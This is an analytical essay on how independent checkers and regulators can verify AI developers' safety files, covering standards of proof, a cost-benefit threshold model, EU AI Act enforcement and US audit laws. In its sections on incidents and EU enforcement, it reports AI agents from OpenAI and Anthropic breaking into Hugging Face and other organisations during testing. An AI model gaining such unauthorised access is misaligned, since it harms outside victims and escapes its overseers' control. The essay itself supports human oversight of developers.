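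Routine access can find problems that nobody suspects. METR did not need a trigger for its exercise with OpenAI and three other companies in February and March 2026, although the companies had to agree to take part. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about four months later, but a checker who visits for a month cannot be expected to prevent that.

Just preparing for a checker can also reveal problems. Anthropic found the first three of its four cybersecurity incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. The search missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This much wider search found the same four incidents and no others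 as serious.

Routine access works better when the problem is more common. Suppose contractors account for 1% of all conversations with a model and the filters don't run on any of them. A checker who picks 300 conversations at random and looks up whether the filters ran on each has about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, because the chance of finding none is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The developer would have to produce only 300 short records.

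Random checks would be very unlikely to find the four break-ins. If each break-in had left a single transcript among the 481 million, a checker who read a million at random would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing any of them. To find events this rare, a checker has to search all the records with software, as Anthropic did, or hear about them from a victim or an employee.

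## How strong the evidence must be

A missing test run or a former employee's complaint rarely proves that a safety file is wrong. Letting a checker look beyond the file on too little evidence can delay an honest developer for no good reason, while requiring too much evidence leaves serious errors hidden. The right amount depends mainly on how burdensome the check would be and how much harm it could prevent.

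### A scale of standards

The weakest standard requires the checker to show nothing, which amounts to routine access. The next standard, used in customs, is reason to doubt. A checker can meet it by pointing to something specific that needs explaining, such as 40 missing run numbers.

Reasonable suspicion is a standard from American policing. An officer who wants to stop someone briefly, or pat down their clothes for a weapon, needs "specific and articulable facts" rather than a hunch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026). An arrest requires probable cause, meaning a fair probability of criminal activity, which can be below 50%.

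In most civil lawsuits, a claim must be more likely than not to be true, meaning a probability above 50%. Clear and convincing evidence must make the claim highly probable. The US Supreme Court's *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about confining a man to a mental hospital, explains that courts typically use this standard when someone alleges fraud, partly because a wrong finding would damage the defendant's reputation. The English fraud test for stopping a bank payment probably requires similarly strong evidence.

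In the same case, the judges described a standard of proof as a way of dividing the risk of error between the two sides. If an independent checker reads logs that turn out to be fine, it wastes some time and money, but if it wrongly announces that a developer lied, it may ruin the company. It makes sense to require clear and convincing evidence for the announcement and much weaker evidence for reading the logs.

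The legal terms are imprecise. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports how 124 American judges, nearly all from state trial courts, translated them into percentages. On average, the judges put reasonable suspicion at 42%, probable cause at 50%, more likely than not at 54%, and clear and convincing evidence at 73%. Their answers on reasonable suspicion had a standard deviation of 22.5 percentage points, so one judge might easily mean 20% and another 65%.

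An earlier survey of federal judges by the law professor McCauliff put reasonable suspicion at 31% on average. The legal scholar Kerr notes that the 166 judges in that survey who quantified probable cause gave figures from 10% to 90%. A developer and a checker who wrote "reasonable suspicion" into a contract could therefore have very different thresholds in mind.

### Suspicion and selection

In September 1975 a US workplace safety inspector visited Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to see the areas where employees worked. Bill Barlow, who ran the firm, asked whether anyone had complained. The inspector said no, the firm had turned up in the agency's selection process. Barlow asked for a search warrant and refused to let the inspector in when he did not have one.

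In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled five to three that the agency needed a warrant or its equivalent. But the agency could get one without any evidence that Barlow's was breaking the rules, as long as it showed that it had picked the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as how many people work in each industry and how often the agency wants to inspect.

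The agency could also rely on specific evidence of a violation. In one case before OSHRC, the US tribunal for workplace safety disputes, a magistrate had issued a warrant after someone phoned to complain about unguarded machines at a textile plant in Maine.

The Supreme Court objected that inspectors without warrants had "almost unbridled discretion" over when and whom to search. The agency had claimed the Idaho visit was part of an inspection programme, but had not described the programme or explained why it covered Barlow's. A warrant would also have shown Barlow what the inspector could examine. The three dissenting judges thought the agency needed no warrant for a routine inspection, and that a court could not properly issue one without probable cause.

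The majority relied on the US Supreme Court's *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), in which a San Francisco tenant refused to admit a housing inspector. The Court accepted that police could not search a whole city for stolen goods. But housing inspections are meant to make every building safe, including those whose owners don't know anything is wrong, and experts agreed that only regular inspections of all buildings would achieve this. The Court found no ready test of reasonableness except "balancing the need to search against the invasion which the search entails".

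An AI checker's job is more like a housing inspector's than a police officer's. The checker wants every safety file to be accurate, and a developer may not know that its own file is wrong. The constitutional rule limits governments, while a hired auditor can look at whatever its contract allows, but both can distinguish between checks based on suspicion and checks based on neutral selection.

A neutral plan for AI would have to work differently, though. Choosing companies at random would achieve little, because so few build frontier models that a checker could visit them all. The plan could instead choose which records the checker reads, for example by drawing at random ten of a model's tests, or three weeks of the records that show when the model's filters ran.

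### When looking is worth the cost

The balance the judges described can also take the form of a calculation with four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the file contains a material misstatement.
- *d* is the chance that looking will find the misstatement, if there is one.
- *H* is the harm that finding it would avoid.
- *c* is the full cost of looking, including the developer's time, any delay and the risk of leaks.

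The expected benefit of looking is *p* × *d* × *H*, so the checker should look when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*.

Dividing both sides by *dH* gives the threshold, the lowest probability of a misstatement that makes looking worthwhile:

*p\** = *c* / (*dH*).

Suppose *H* is $500 million and *d* is 0.4, so *dH* is $200 million. These figures, like the others in the example, are illustrative. *H* has to be an average because most misstatements would never hurt anyone. It could represent a one-in-twenty chance of a $10 billion disaster.

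A records check, in which the checker reads the logs behind some of the developer's tests, costs $2 million and is worthwhile if *p* is above 2/200, or 1%. An intrusive inspection, with staff interviews, new tests and access to the developer's systems, costs $40 million and is worthwhile if *p* is above 20%. A pause in the model's release costs $300 million. It would avert the harm even if nobody found the misstatement, so *d* drops out and the threshold is 300/500, or 60%.

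Courts also demand less proof for milder intrusions, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The formula does the same, because a milder intrusion has a lower *c*. Unlike a fixed legal standard such as reasonable suspicion, the formula also lowers the threshold when the possible harm is greater or the checker's methods are better.

### What a warning sign adds

Suppose that 3% of safety files contain a material misstatement. Of 1,000 files, 30 are then bad and 970 are sound. Suppose also that a warning sign, such as an unexplained gap in the run numbers, appears in 60% of bad files and 6% of sound ones. It will appear in 18 bad files and about 58 sound ones, so a file with the sign has about a 24% chance (18 out of 76) of being bad.

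| Step | Cost | Threshold | Before the sign (3%) | After the sign (24%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records check | $2m | 1% | Justified | Justified |
| Intrusive inspection | $40m | 20% | Not justified | Justified |
| Pause in release | $300m | 60% | Not justified | Not justified |

The sign is ten times as common in bad files as in sound ones, yet about three-quarters of the files that show it are sound. It therefore justifies an investigation but not an accusation. A second sign of the same strength would raise the chance that the file is bad to about 76%, enough to justify a pause, but only if the two signs were independent, which two gaps left by the same careless report writer would not be.

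The checker should still start with the records check, even though a 24% chance of a misstatement is enough to justify an inspection. If the check finds a misstatement, the checker no longer has to rely on a probability, and a pause is justified. If it finds nothing, the chance of a misstatement falls to about 16%, because the check would have caught 40% of the bad files. That is below the threshold for an inspection, so the checker can stop.

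This assumes the inspection is no better at finding misstatements that the records check missed. If interviews and new tests would find 60% of those remaining misstatements, the inspection's threshold would drop to about 13% and the checker should go ahead with it.

A law that allowed the inspection only on reasonable suspicion might prevent it. The judges in *Legal Standards By The Numbers* put that standard at 42% on average, and the federal judges put it at 31%, both above 24%. Legislators who want checkers to act on a sign like this one would do better to state in the law that it is sufficient than to rely on officials to interpret "reasonable suspicion" generously.

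### If the inputs are wrong

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often AI safety files contain material misstatements. If the rate is 1% instead of 3%, the warning sign raises the probability of a misstatement in the file to only about 9%, and the inspection is a waste of money. If the rate is 10%, the sign raises that probability to about 53%, which is still not enough to justify a pause.

The checker may also misjudge how strong the sign is as evidence. If honest developers are often careless with run numbers, so that 20% of accurate files have gaps, a gap raises the chance of a misstatement from 3% to only about 8%. A checker that has read only suspicious files will find it hard to notice this mistake, because it doesn't know how often accurate files have gaps.

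A checker with poor methods needs stronger evidence to justify looking beyond the file. If *d* is 0.1 instead of 0.4, the threshold rises to 4% for the records check and 80% for the inspection. The checker could no longer justify a records check on a file with no warning sign.

The estimate of harm is probably the most disputed input, and the thresholds depend heavily on it. If *H* is $5 billion, they fall to 0.1%, 2% and 6%. The inspection is then worthwhile for any file, and a single warning sign justifies a pause. If *H* is $50 million, neither the inspection nor the pause is ever worthwhile. The inspection would cost at least 80% of the harm it might prevent and would often miss the problem, and a pause would cost six times as much as the harm.

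Two of the table's answers stay the same when any one of these changes is made. A records check is still worth making after a warning sign, and a pause is still not worthwhile before one. The case for an inspection is much less secure. Even with the original figures, its expected benefit after the sign is about $47 million against a cost of $40 million, so it would no longer be worthwhile if the cost rose to $50 million.

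Random checks would help replace the guesses with evidence. If a checker examined 100 randomly chosen test reports and found misstatements in two, the true number would be about five, since the check misses 60% of them. Because two is a small count, the true number might easily be half or double that estimate, but a rough estimate would still be better than none.

### Making a false file unprofitable

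So far *p* has been fixed, but a developer that expects a check may be less willing to lie. If the developer cares only about money, a false file does not pay when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain from lying.

Suppose a false file would earn a developer $200 million by letting it release a model early. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) proposes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. If one falsehood continued for 180 days, the maximum penalty would be $180 million, so lying would be profitable even if the developer was certain to be caught. Over 365 days, the maximum would be $365 million, and lying would stop being profitable once the chance of detection passed 200/365, or about 55%.

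A records check that finds 40% of misstatements would not be enough, because the expected penalty after a year would be $146 million, less than the gain. If the checker had to wait for the warning sign, which appears in 60% of bad files, the chance of detection would fall to 24% and the expected penalty to about $88 million. A deliberate liar would also try to remove the sign. Two independent records checks on every file would catch 64% of misstatements and raise the expected penalty to about $234 million, which is more than the gain.

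Under a daily penalty, a developer that lies pays less if it is caught early. If a good checker exposed the falsehood after 30 days, the maximum penalty would be $30 million. Taking away the developer's gain as well would help deter lying. Detection after a year would then cost the developer $565 million, and lying would become unprofitable once the chance of detection reached about 35%.

Detection could also lose a developer customers and bring lawsuits, and several falsehoods might count as several violations. But a court could impose less than the maximum penalty. The bill also bans false statements in a model's release report only if the developer makes them knowingly, so it would not punish a developer for honestly believing that its filters covered all traffic, as Anthropic apparently did for eleven months.

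### The case for requiring a trigger

Developers have several reasons to want a checker to produce specific grounds for suspicion before looking. The simplest is that reviews are expensive, because they take engineers away from their normal work and long ones can delay a release. That is a good reason to require evidence before a $40 million inspection, but a weak one for requiring it before a $2 million records check, which is worthwhile even if only 1% of files are bad.

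Developers also have secrets to protect. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues in its court brief in *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* that an administrative search is reasonable only if it is clearly connected to the government's interest. Lu, who is concerned with users' secrets, argues in *Compute Monitoring* that a government may be carrying out an unconstitutional search if it compels cloud companies to hand over users' data.

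These are reasons to limit what the checker reads, whether or not it has a trigger. The logs of a biology test contain the testers' prompts but no customer conversations. A checker could ask for a record of when a filter ran, without the text of any conversation, to find out whether the filter covers all traffic.

The strongest objection to routine access is that leaks could cause harm well beyond the developer. Suppose each records check has a one-in-1,000 chance of a leak that does $5 billion of damage, perhaps because the logs contain useful instructions for making a weapon. That adds $5 million to the expected cost of the check and raises the threshold from 1% to 3.5%, so a check is no longer justified without a warning sign.

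The answer is to make the check safer. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would let a developer require its auditor to read material on the premises and forbid note-taking or copying. If such precautions cut the risk of a leak to one in 10,000, the threshold would be 1.25% and the check would be worthwhile again. But an auditor who can't take notes works more slowly and may miss contradictions, so a developer should have to justify the restrictions for the material they cover.

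A hostile official might use routine access to harass a company. Requiring a trigger gives limited protection, since almost any long file contains something to question. A random draw protects the company better because the official does not choose what to examine.

American courts have other ways to restrain officials. Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* describes a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand. The Court held that hotel owners who object must be able to get a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they face a penalty.

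Courts may also stop officials from using the lower standard for another purpose. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to issue an administrative inspection warrant, which requires weaker evidence than a criminal search warrant, for a workplace immigration raid, according to Inside Privacy. An AI law could similarly bar a checker from using its access to test logs to investigate unrelated matters, such as the developer's taxes.

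Developers also want to plan a release without worrying that a checker will reopen the file. Requiring a trigger does not give them that assurance, because a former employee may come forward at any time. A deadline for routine checks would help more. The rule could give the checker 30 days to draw its sample and read the records, and allow it to return later only if a new fact emerges.

### The case for routine access

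The argument for routine access is that some problems, such as the gap in Anthropic's filters, leave no outward sign, so a checker who may look only at suspicious files will miss them.

In the example, 12 of the 30 bad files do not show the warning sign. They are among 924 files that raise no questions, so about 1.3% of those files are bad, just above the 1% threshold for a records check. A checker should therefore read some records for every file, including those that look fine.

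A developer could fairly object that the margin is very small. The expected benefit of checking a file with no warning sign is about $2.6 million, against a cost of $2 million, and the calculation depends on guesses.

Deterrence makes the case stronger. Suppose the prospect of routine checks reduced the share of bad files from 3% to 2.5%. If each bad file causes $500 million of harm, that reduction would be worth $2.5 million per file, which is more than a check costs, even if the checker found nothing. Deterrence on this scale would require larger penalties or better detection than in the calculation above, at least for developers that think only about money. An honest developer might also correct its mistakes while preparing its records for a check.

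Supporters of routine access can also point out that the people at risk never agreed to it. This is a good reason to count all the harm to them in *H*, not just the developer's potential losses. It does not make every search worthwhile, because a burdensome search that is unlikely to find anything does little for those people.

If developers learn which logs the checker routinely reads and neglect the rest, *d* could fall too low to justify the check. The checker should therefore vary its sample and methods, as auditors do.

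Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could see a very large developer's unredacted records at any time, but the government could issue a final order restricting a model only with a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). This is consistent with the formula, in which a pause needs far stronger evidence than a records check.

### Would a possible catastrophe justify any search?

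If the possible harm is large enough, the formula seems to justify any inspection or pause. Suppose someone puts *H* at $1 trillion, the cost of a terrible pandemic. With *d* still at 0.4, the $40 million inspection is worthwhile if the chance of a misstatement is one in 10,000. A $300 million pause is worthwhile at three in 10,000. Hardly any developer could show that its file was that reliable, so a checker could inspect everything and stop any release.

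*H* is the harm that finding the misstatement would avoid on average, not the harm of the worst imaginable disaster. If one misstatement in 1,000 would lead to a trillion-dollar disaster and the others would do no harm, *H* is $1 billion. The threshold is then 10% for the inspection and 30% for the pause. With the warning sign at 24%, the checker should inspect but not stop the release.

High stakes can also make looking more dangerous. If a model's answers could help someone start a pandemic, a leak of those answers from the checker's office might do the same. A pause could let a less careful rival take the lead. A calculation that includes pandemics in *H* must also include these dangers in *c*.

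A search also needs a reasonable chance of finding the problem. Reading all of an executive's private messages is very unlikely to reveal whether a biology test was too easy. Even when several searches pass the threshold, a checker with a limited budget must choose between them. For $40 million, it could either inspect one file with a warning sign, for an expected benefit of $47 million, or make 20 records checks on files it knows nothing about, each with a 3% chance of containing a misstatement, for a total expected benefit of $120 million.

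The US Supreme Court considered a smaller version of this problem in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). In October 1995 an anonymous caller told the Miami-Dade police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. The Department of Justice argued in its brief that the nature and immediacy of a threat should count in deciding whether suspicion was reasonable. The Court unanimously held that the tip alone did not justify a stop and frisk. It refused to make an exception for guns because the police could then ask for the same exception for drugs.

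But the Supreme Court did not rule out a search on weak evidence if the danger was great enough. It expressly left open whether a report of a person carrying a bomb would need the same signs of reliability. A bomb may explode before anyone can check the tip, and patting someone down takes only seconds. A checker with doubts about a safety file usually has time to read some records before doing anything more drastic, but it might not if a model was already attacking other people's computers.

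The objection is still partly right. For some models, a careful estimate of *H* might be $20 billion, even after allowing for how rarely a misstatement would lead to disaster. The threshold for a $40 million inspection would then be 0.5%, so inspecting every such model would be worthwhile unless its file was known to be exceptionally reliable. A regulator that believed this estimate should schedule the inspections openly, so that checkers don't have to invent a suspicion each time.

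## The European Union: documents first, model evaluation second

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can look beyond a developer's safety file without first suspecting that anything is wrong. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. These powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission would normally ask for documents before testing a model, but it can go straight to testing the most advanced models.

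### From monitoring to fines

The heaviest duties fall on developers whose models carry "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

Under article 89, the AI Office monitors whether developers comply. Companies that build products on somebody else's model can also complain to the Office, and must describe the facts and name the rules they think the developer has broken.

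A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. Under article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The panel must explain its reasons, and a majority of its members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The standard of evidence seems similar to the "reason to doubt" in customs, but it is probably harder to meet because 31 experts must agree, rather than one customs officer.

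The Commission can ask for documents under article 91 with or without an alert. It may request records that developers must keep under the Act, or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. It must state its purpose and set a deadline but needs no grounds for suspicion, so this is routine access to records. The Commission could ask for the logs of a biology test, or for 300 randomly chosen records of whether a model's filters ran. A request for such filter records might have exposed the gap that Anthropic missed for eleven months.

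The Commission may then evaluate the model itself under article 92. Neither article gives it an express power to interview staff, so it may have to rely on written answers or on a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its tests and safeguards.

Under article 93, the Commission may then request measures where "necessary and appropriate". It can ask for new safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but the article sets no specific standard of evidence for this harsher measure. EU institutions must act proportionately, so a court would probably expect strong evidence, but article 93 does not specify how strong it must be.

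Under article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses such a request up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules, refusing access to a model, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A developer that carelessly and wrongly told the Commission that its filters covered all traffic could therefore be fined, even if it believed what it said.

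These fines could deter lying better than a fixed daily penalty. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion gains €200 million from a false file. The maximum fine is €600 million. If a records check has a 40% chance of catching the lie and the Commission would impose the maximum, the expected fine is €240 million, which is more than the developer gains.

### Two gateways to the model

Article 92 allows the AI Office to conduct an evaluation on either of two grounds, but it must first consult the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives. The AI Office may assess a developer's compliance "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient". It may also "investigate systemic risks at Union level", particularly "following a qualified alert".

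The words "in particular" make an alert the leading example of a reason to investigate, but do not require one. The AI Office could act without an alert from the panel, after an incident, a newspaper report or its own reading of a safety file. This ground for investigating has no stated standard of evidence. The Commission must give reasons when it requests access to the model, but the release of a much more capable model might be reason enough.

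The compliance gateway applies to any general-purpose model, not just those with systemic risk. However, the Commission apparently must first send a formal request under article 91 and find the answer insufficient. Documents that a developer volunteers do not seem to count.

### What "insufficient" could mean

Suppose a developer reports that its model completed 9 of 150 laboratory-planning tasks, or 6%, and concludes that the model cannot give material help with a biological weapon. The Commission asks for all 150 transcripts.

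The developer might send only 100 of the 150 transcripts and say that it deleted the rest, so information is missing. Or it might send all 150, but these might show that it stopped the model after a few minutes each time. That reply is complete but unconvincing, because nobody can tell what the model would have done with more time. Or the transcripts might be complete and the test might look demanding, but a former employee says that the developer replaced the most successful runs with failures. The transcripts would then be sufficient if they were genuine.

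The Commission's power to evaluate the model under the compliance gateway depends on how widely it may read the word:

| Developer's reply | "Insufficient" covers only missing information | It also covers unconvincing information | It also covers suspected falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 transcripts deleted | May evaluate | May evaluate | May evaluate |
| All transcripts, weak test | May not | May evaluate | May evaluate |
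| All transcripts, alleged swaps | May not | May not | May evaluate |

The narrowest meaning is circular in the same way as the Kingston Cotton Mill rule. A developer would probably argue for it, and could point out that the Act has a separate penalty for false information, so the Commission should prove the falsehood and impose a fine. But the Commission may have to test the model to get that proof. If it reran the tasks and the model completed 45, the developer would have to explain why its own figure was nine.

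The wording also favours the widest meaning of "insufficient". The purpose of the evaluation is "to assess compliance", so information is insufficient whenever the Commission cannot tell from it whether the developer has complied. Not every doubt justifies an evaluation, because the Commission should be able to say what it cannot determine and why another document would not settle it. If the developer's test was weak, for example, the Commission could first ask whether the developer had also run a longer one. No court has ruled on this, and the Commission has not yet announced an evaluation.

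The argument may matter less for a frontier model than it appears from the table. Help with biological weapons is a systemic risk, so the Commission could use the systemic-risk gateway whichever reply it received. It would need the compliance gateway for less advanced models, or to check duties unrelated to systemic risk.

### Access, experts and the right to be heard

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules for evaluations and fines. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

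The Commission may ask to use a model through its API, the interface that customers' software uses. It may also ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and access to the computers that run it. It can request all the access the developer's employees have, and potentially more. If necessary, it can make the developer stop logging the Commission's activity, since the logs would show what the Commission was testing.

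The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and the developer must provide the elements "necessary" to achieve them. These words could lead to different results. Access to the weights might be appropriate for repeating a biology test, because it would work, but it would hardly be necessary if the API gave the same answers. A developer worried about theft would do better to rely on "necessary". The regulation does not explicitly require the Commission to try the least intrusive method first, but it does require the Commission to specify the means and conditions of access in its decision, partly to ensure proportionality.

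The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. It can find them through an open call, a standing list or public procurement, or choose members of the scientific panel directly. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This could be awkward, because evaluators gain much of their experience of frontier models by working with the companies. METR, for example, has an agreement with OpenAI. The Commission would have to consider that agreement, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify an evaluator under the regulation.

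A developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end an appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them.

Under the regulation, a developer has no right to a hearing before it gives access, but it gets one when the Commission is considering a fine and sends its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file. Holding the hearing at this stage is sensible because an evaluation usually costs a developer much less than a fine of 3% of its turnover.

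Orders in urgent cases are harder to defend on that ground. If there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. It needs only a "prima facie finding" that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence points that way at first sight. Such a finding may require a probability well below the 60% chance of a misstatement that justified a pause in the earlier calculation, though that threshold would be lower if the possible harm were greater. The regulation sets no explicit time limit for these orders.

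### When the Code of Practice requires outside evaluators

Developers can comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's rules on external testing are in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, and the Future of Life Institute has a copy online.

Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time they release the model. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The report must contain all the relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, or more if the AI Office asks. The AI Office therefore starts with a much fuller file than the public has.

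Five samples are still very few. If one in ten runs crashed before the model could answer, five samples would include such a run only about 41% of the time, while 50 samples would include one more than 99% of the time. The developer also draws the samples, so they are more useful for finding honest mistakes than for detecting deliberate selection.

As a routine requirement before release, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators must get adequate access, information, computing power and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

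Under one of two exceptions, a signatory can skip external testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the model must score no higher on relevant quick tests, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The signatory must also know of no other difference likely to raise the risk materially. This exception makes sense for a smaller version of an existing model, but it relies heavily on the developer's own scores. The developer may have released the reference model before the Code appeared, so a new model could avoid outside tests because it resembles an old one that never had any.

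The other exception applies if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but it does not have to delay the release until an evaluator is available. For both exceptions, the developer itself decides that the exception applies and justifies this in its report. If the justification is weak, the AI Office has a good reason to ask for records or test the model.

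Signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model after release, unless it qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The access must cover the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and, if available, their chains of thought. With this access, an evaluator could rerun a test like the RNA test on Mythos 5.1 with a larger token allowance. The developer may not retaliate over the findings if the evaluator follows certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

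### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. About ten companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Because the Commission questioned them as a group, it did not have to accuse any of them. Virkkunen said it had also sent them guidance on how to conduct external evaluations.

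The AI Office has since concentrated on OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic, whose models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. That finding led the Office to request information, but it would not by itself have allowed the Office to evaluate the models to assess compliance, because the companies had not supplied those documents under article 91.

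In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained that on 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Both had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This is a serious weakness in a system that starts with documents. Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

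The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

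The Commission may request more records or evaluate a model without first opening formal proceedings, provided that the Act covers the model. Formal proceedings would be a step towards a fine.

### The dispute over models still in testing

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* gives this definition alongside the Commission's power to evaluate models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that because the incidents happened during tests, lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to them.

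Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This argument fits the definition badly, because a developer places a model on the market by supplying it to others, and an agent that escapes from a test has not been supplied to anyone. The argument still has some appeal, since the victim of a break-in suffers the same damage whether or not the model was on the market.

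Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. KultureGeek points to article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that arise from development. The breach would then be the developer's poor assessment, not the escape itself. This argument would be strongest if the model involved was already on the market. If the developer released the model later, the Commission could ask whether the risk assessment for the release took the escape into account.

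Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the Code, in which signatories recognise that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. This makes it harder for them to argue that testing is outside the Commission's remit. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the legal powers in the Act.

If the lawyers who favour a narrow reading are right, the Commission cannot demand access to a model that a company has never released and uses only for its own research. It could still question the company about its other models, but outsiders have the least evidence about models used only internally.

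## United States laws and bills on auditors' access

California and New York require developers of frontier models to publish safety information, and California has begun to regulate the people who audit AI companies. Neither state generally requires these developers to open their records to an outside auditor. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require them to do so even if the auditor has no reason to suspect a problem. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

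### California and New York

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks.

The ban applies even if the developer did not know its statement was false. But under the good-faith exemption, a developer that wrongly says its filters cover all traffic can escape liability if it had reasonable grounds to believe they did. A recent check of the traffic records would probably be enough, but repeating what the filters' designers said a year earlier might not be.

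Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. SB 53 does not count each day as a separate violation. In the earlier example, where a false file earned a developer $200 million, the penalty for a single false statement would be at most half a percent of the gain. SB 53 also does not give auditors access to the evidence, so the attorney general would usually need an incident, a leak or an employee's report to start an inquiry.

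On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors. AB 1405 sets up a register that auditors must join, and SB 813 lets them apply for the higher status of independent verification organization (IVO). Neither law requires developers to be audited, according to Mondaq.

From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered" audit in California. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a review of whether a developer does so would probably count, but a university's test of a model's hacking skills probably would not.

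A registered auditor may not have any interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and may not evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. A buyer whose letter of credit requires a certificate from an "independent" inspector does not get these protections unless the letter states them.

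The auditor's report must cover the scope, objectives and limitations of the audit, the results with supporting documentation, remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. It must also include a signed and dated statement of compliance. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years.

Mondaq lists no right to see records among the provisions of either law, so an auditor would probably have to negotiate access in its contract. If the developer withheld its test logs, the auditor could at least record this as a limitation.

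To become an IVO, an auditor must show California's Government Operations Agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and identifying suitable methods. A developer has a modest reason to hire one because, if somebody sues over harm caused by a model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the lawsuit. According to Mondaq, courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor, though the exact meaning is unclear. Courts would need to read the section on limitations carefully, or a developer could get the same credit for a shallow audit as for a thorough one.

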